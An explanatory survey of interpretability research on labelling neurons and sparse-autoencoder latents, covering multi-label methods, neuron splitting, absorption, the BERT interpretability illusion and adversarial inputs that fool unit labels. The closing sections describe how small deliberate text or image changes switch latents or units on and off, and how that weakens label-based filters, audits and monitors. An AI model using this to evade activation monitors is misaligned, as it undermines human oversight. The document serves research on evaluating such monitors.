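*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that gives every neuron five labels. The method takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but the method gave it labels about quantities, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

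To test each label, the researchers had a language model write texts for it, then compared the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on ordinary texts. The table gives the AUROC, which is about 0.5 for random guessing.

| Units | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single label from another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
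| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column overstates the method's performance because the best of five labels is more likely to score well by luck than a single label. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The fair baseline for the score of 0.85 is therefore 0.65, and the improvement is still clear. A typical PRISM label was about as good as OpenAI's single label, so the benefit comes from having several labels.

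The low scores for latents may be partly due to the scoring formula, which counts a tie as a failure. Latents have zero activation on most text, so ties could be common.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of labels per neuron vary. A language model writes broad descriptions of a neuron and splits them into single conditions, and a clustering program groups similar conditions. The model then rewrites one label from each group up to five times, guided by how well the label predicts activations. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had 4.5 to 5.5 labels on average, depending on the layer, and neurons in two smaller models had 2.2 to 2.5. Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for instance from 0.33 to 0.39 in one layer of Llama.

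These counts probably overstate the number of unrelated meanings. One Llama neuron's three labels were the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere. These are arguably one meaning at three levels of detail. The researchers also examined only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. The procedure can also lose a meaning. Another neuron's first description was about words like "calculate", but none of its six final labels mentions them.

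### Splitting a neuron by its causes

Both methods group inputs by their content. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attribution to group them by which neurons in the layer below activate the neuron being labeled. If two unrelated things activate a neuron, they probably do so through different neurons in that layer.

Suppose the piano neuron's activation is 4 × keys + 3 × net + 2 × lines, where "keys", "net" and "lines" are neurons in the layer below. A piano activates "keys" and "lines", so the contributions are 4, 0 and 2. For a tennis court they are 0, 3 and 2. A clustering program separates the two patterns, and the method then divides the weights between two new units:

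piano part = 4 × keys + 1 × lines

tennis part = 3 × net + 1 × lines

The "lines" neuron matters to both, so each part gets half of its weight. For a piano, the parts' activations are 5 and 1, which add up to the original 6. The sum also matches the original activation for every other input, so the rest of the network works exactly as before.

Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on DINOv2, a vision network. For each unit, they took the inputs that activate it most and scored how similar those inputs are to each other, according to the network's own activations. The original neurons scored 36.2, the parts 64.9 and the best type of latent 56.9. Replacing the layer with its reconstruction from those latents lowered the network's accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%, while using the parts left accuracy unchanged.

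Splitting each neuron into parts creates more units to label, up to eight times as many in this test. Parts of different neurons may also represent the same concept, because the method treats each neuron separately. The parts' activations are rarely zero and can be negative, so even a part with a clear main meaning has many weak activations to explain.

### How far latents help

Some types of sparse autoencoder produce latents with less mixed meanings than others. In the DINOv2 test, five newer types scored well above the neurons, at 47.6 to 56.9, while the original type (19.3) and one other (22.6) scored well below them. Among the language model units in the PRISM study, each given five labels, Gemma's latents had the labels closest in meaning to one another.

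Latents have problems too, such as splitting, where a general concept is divided among several narrower latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may end up as separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. Each label would be correct, but a search of the labels for the general concept would miss it, even if the model uses that concept. The same paper notes that many latents are approximately mixtures of a smaller set of more basic ones, so some superposition remains.

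The other problem, absorption, makes a label wrong on particular inputs. Suppose an autoencoder's training loss adds a penalty of 1 for each active latent. If it has one latent for mammals and one for pigs, a picture of a pig activates both, for a penalty of 2. But the pig latent can include everything the mammal latent would have added. The mammal latent can then stay off for pigs, which halves the penalty, and the autoencoder still reconstructs the activations just as well. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports this behaviour in a small artificial example and proves that it lowers the autoencoder's training loss whenever one concept occurs only together with another.

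The mammal latent now responds to every mammal except pigs. In real cases, the exceptions follow a less clear pattern. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes how a latent for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

Absorption lowers a label's precision, but activating examples can't reveal it because they all fit the label. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a latent is active on seven of ten inputs that show its concept and other latents cover the remaining three, so absorption is 30% and the label's precision is 70%. (Papers on absorption call the 70% figure recall.) If the latents active on the missed inputs all stand for special cases of the concept, the likely cause is absorption rather than an ordinary mistake in the label.

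### One unit, four collections of text

BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, can summarise a sentence as 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron's activation and looked for the sentences that activated it most in each of four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and novels. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked what a song means. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date, and those in the novels described someone taking out an object such as a business card. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

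To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also both found one for 82% of random mixtures of neurons. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

This happens partly because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's 768-dimensional space, where similar sentences lie close together. In two of those dimensions, for example, questions about songs might lie near (5, 9) and sentences with dates near (5, −9). Both would give the first neuron an activation of about 5, though they have little else in common. The sentences farthest out in any direction also tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other even if that direction doesn't represent anything in the network.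 Annotators contributed too, since some saw patterns far more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Some meanings carried over between collections. For 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance.

The study is better evidence about the labelling method than about neurons in general. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks have a reason to align concepts with single neurons only where something distinguishes single neurons from mixtures of them, such as a ReLU applied to each neuron. The 768 numbers come from the end of a layer, after any such step, so there was little reason to expect single numbers to be more meaningful than mixtures. Labels for neurons inside an MLP block may hold up better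 on other inputs.

Later work on other language models gives this some support. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next word. The passages that activated them most came from at least two of the sources in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. That is reassuring for those neurons, whose role is unusually simple, but according to the paper, others could still mislead if they are most active in only one kind of text. PRISM's labels come from a single collection of web pages and, as its paper acknowledges, may miss patterns that are rare there.

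A user can check for this problem by labeling a neuron separately on two or three collections of text before combining them. Combining them first can hide the problem. If the ranges of the neuron's top ten activations in two collections don't overlap, the top ten for the combined text all come from one collection and don't show the pattern in the other. In BERT, these ranges overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of collections.

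### Pictures altered to fool the network

An adversarial image is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Dong, Su and colleagues, who had labelled neurons with topics from video captions, used 500,000 such images to test whether neurons detect what their labels describe. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that one unit in the network VGG-16 was most active on birds' heads in ordinary pictures. Among the altered pictures, it was most active on assorted objects, most of which the network had mistaken for birds. It was not active on altered pictures of real birds.

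In general, when the pictures that activated a unit most came from fewer, more closely related categories, its activity on altered pictures followed the network's wrong answer more and the pictures' actual content less.

In a shorter paper with the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) used Network Dissection to count the units that matched an object. They also tried adversarial training as a remedy, which trains the network on ordinary and altered pictures together and penalises any difference between its activations on the two versions of a picture.

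| Network | Units matching objects, ordinary pictures | The same, altered pictures | Altered pictures, after adversarial training | Accuracy lost through adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2% | 10.2% | 11.3% | 10.7 points |
| VGG-16 | 34.6% | 6.4% | 17.4% | 5.6 points |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 6.1% | 6.8% | 12.3 points |

Adversarial training restored a good part of the loss in VGG-16 but almost none in ResNet-18, where it also cost the most accuracy. (The 2017 paper mentions a cost of only 1 to 4 points, but it counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five, and the networks came from a different training run.)

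Texture labels did recover in ResNet-18, where the share of units matching a texture on altered pictures rose from 4.3% to 15.0%. The remedy therefore gave this network more units with stable labels, but mostly for simpler things than objects. ResNet-18 did better on the researchers' own measure of consistency, which is higher when the pictures that activate a unit belong to related categories. By that measure, training closed more than half of the gap between altered pictures and pictures in general.

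### Did the units ever detect objects?

Dong and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the units had never truly detected objects. In their view, the "bird head" unit responds to whatever patches help the network classify an image as a bird, and in ordinary pictures those patches happen to be birds' heads. The opposing view is that a label only has to describe how a unit responds to natural inputs. Adversarial images exist only when someone makes them, so on this view "bird head" is the right label for a unit that picks out birds' heads in every ordinary photograph.

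The measurements fit both views, because the disagreement is about what a label is meant to guarantee. The result is also less surprising than it looks, since a successful adversarial image makes the network give a wrong answer, and when that answer is "bird", a unit that helps to produce it is likely to be active. A label for what the unit promotes would still be right, even though the label for what activates it has failed.

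Superposition may offer another explanation, since Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence linking it to adversarial images. Suppose the directions for 100 other concepts each overlap with the direction for birds by 0.05. Raising each of those concepts by only 0.1 would raise the reading for "bird" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. On this account, the unit does detect birds, but many small changes in other concepts can add up to a false detection.

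Labels that hold on natural inputs are enough for comparing two networks or finding the cause of ordinary mistakes. A filter that blocks pictures when a "weapon" unit is active needs labels that also hold on other inputs, because people will try to get past it. So does an audit of a model whose maker may want to hide something.

In the 2017 study, altered pictures often produced activations in a network's last convolutional layer that were unusual for the category it had chosen. Ranking pictures by how unusual these activations were separated altered pictures from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.82 for AlexNet, 0.85 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-18. After adversarial training, unit labels could also help reveal an altered picture, because they could show that the network's answer relied on units unrelated to the category it chose. For example, when VGG-16 mistook an altered picture of a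 songbird for a moving van, prediction differences traced the answer to units that respond to birds.

### Altered text and latents

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar weakness in latents from three language models. With very small, deliberately chosen changes to a text, they could switch on or off most of the latents they tested. The main exceptions were latents with the lowest activations, many of which may never be active on any text.

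Unlike the image networks, the language models themselves were hardly affected. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations directly could still identify the text's subject or tone, missing it at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The failure therefore seems to come mainly from how the autoencoder converts activations into latents. A monitor that reads the activations directly might avoid it, although these changes were not designed to fool such a monitor.

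For most users, ordinary rewording is a more relevant test. When Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym, about 30% of the most active latents changed. None of the individual latents they were tracking switched on or off, but these were the most and least active ones, which a synonym is least likely to affect. A list of active latents is therefore less reliable towards the bottom. A user can check it by rewording the text a few times and keeping only the latents that stay active.

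A label can also remain accurate about inputs while the latent's effect on the output changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined a latent that indicates whether a particular name is the indirect object of a sentence, as "Mary" is in "John gave Mary a drink". The latent perfectly separated prompts with and without the name in that role (AUROC 1.00), even when the researchers changed the subject matter or reworded the prompts. But ablating it had less effect on the model's answers to the reworded prompts. The latent would therefore be good for monitoring whether the model represents the name in that role, but much less reliable for stopping the model from saying it.
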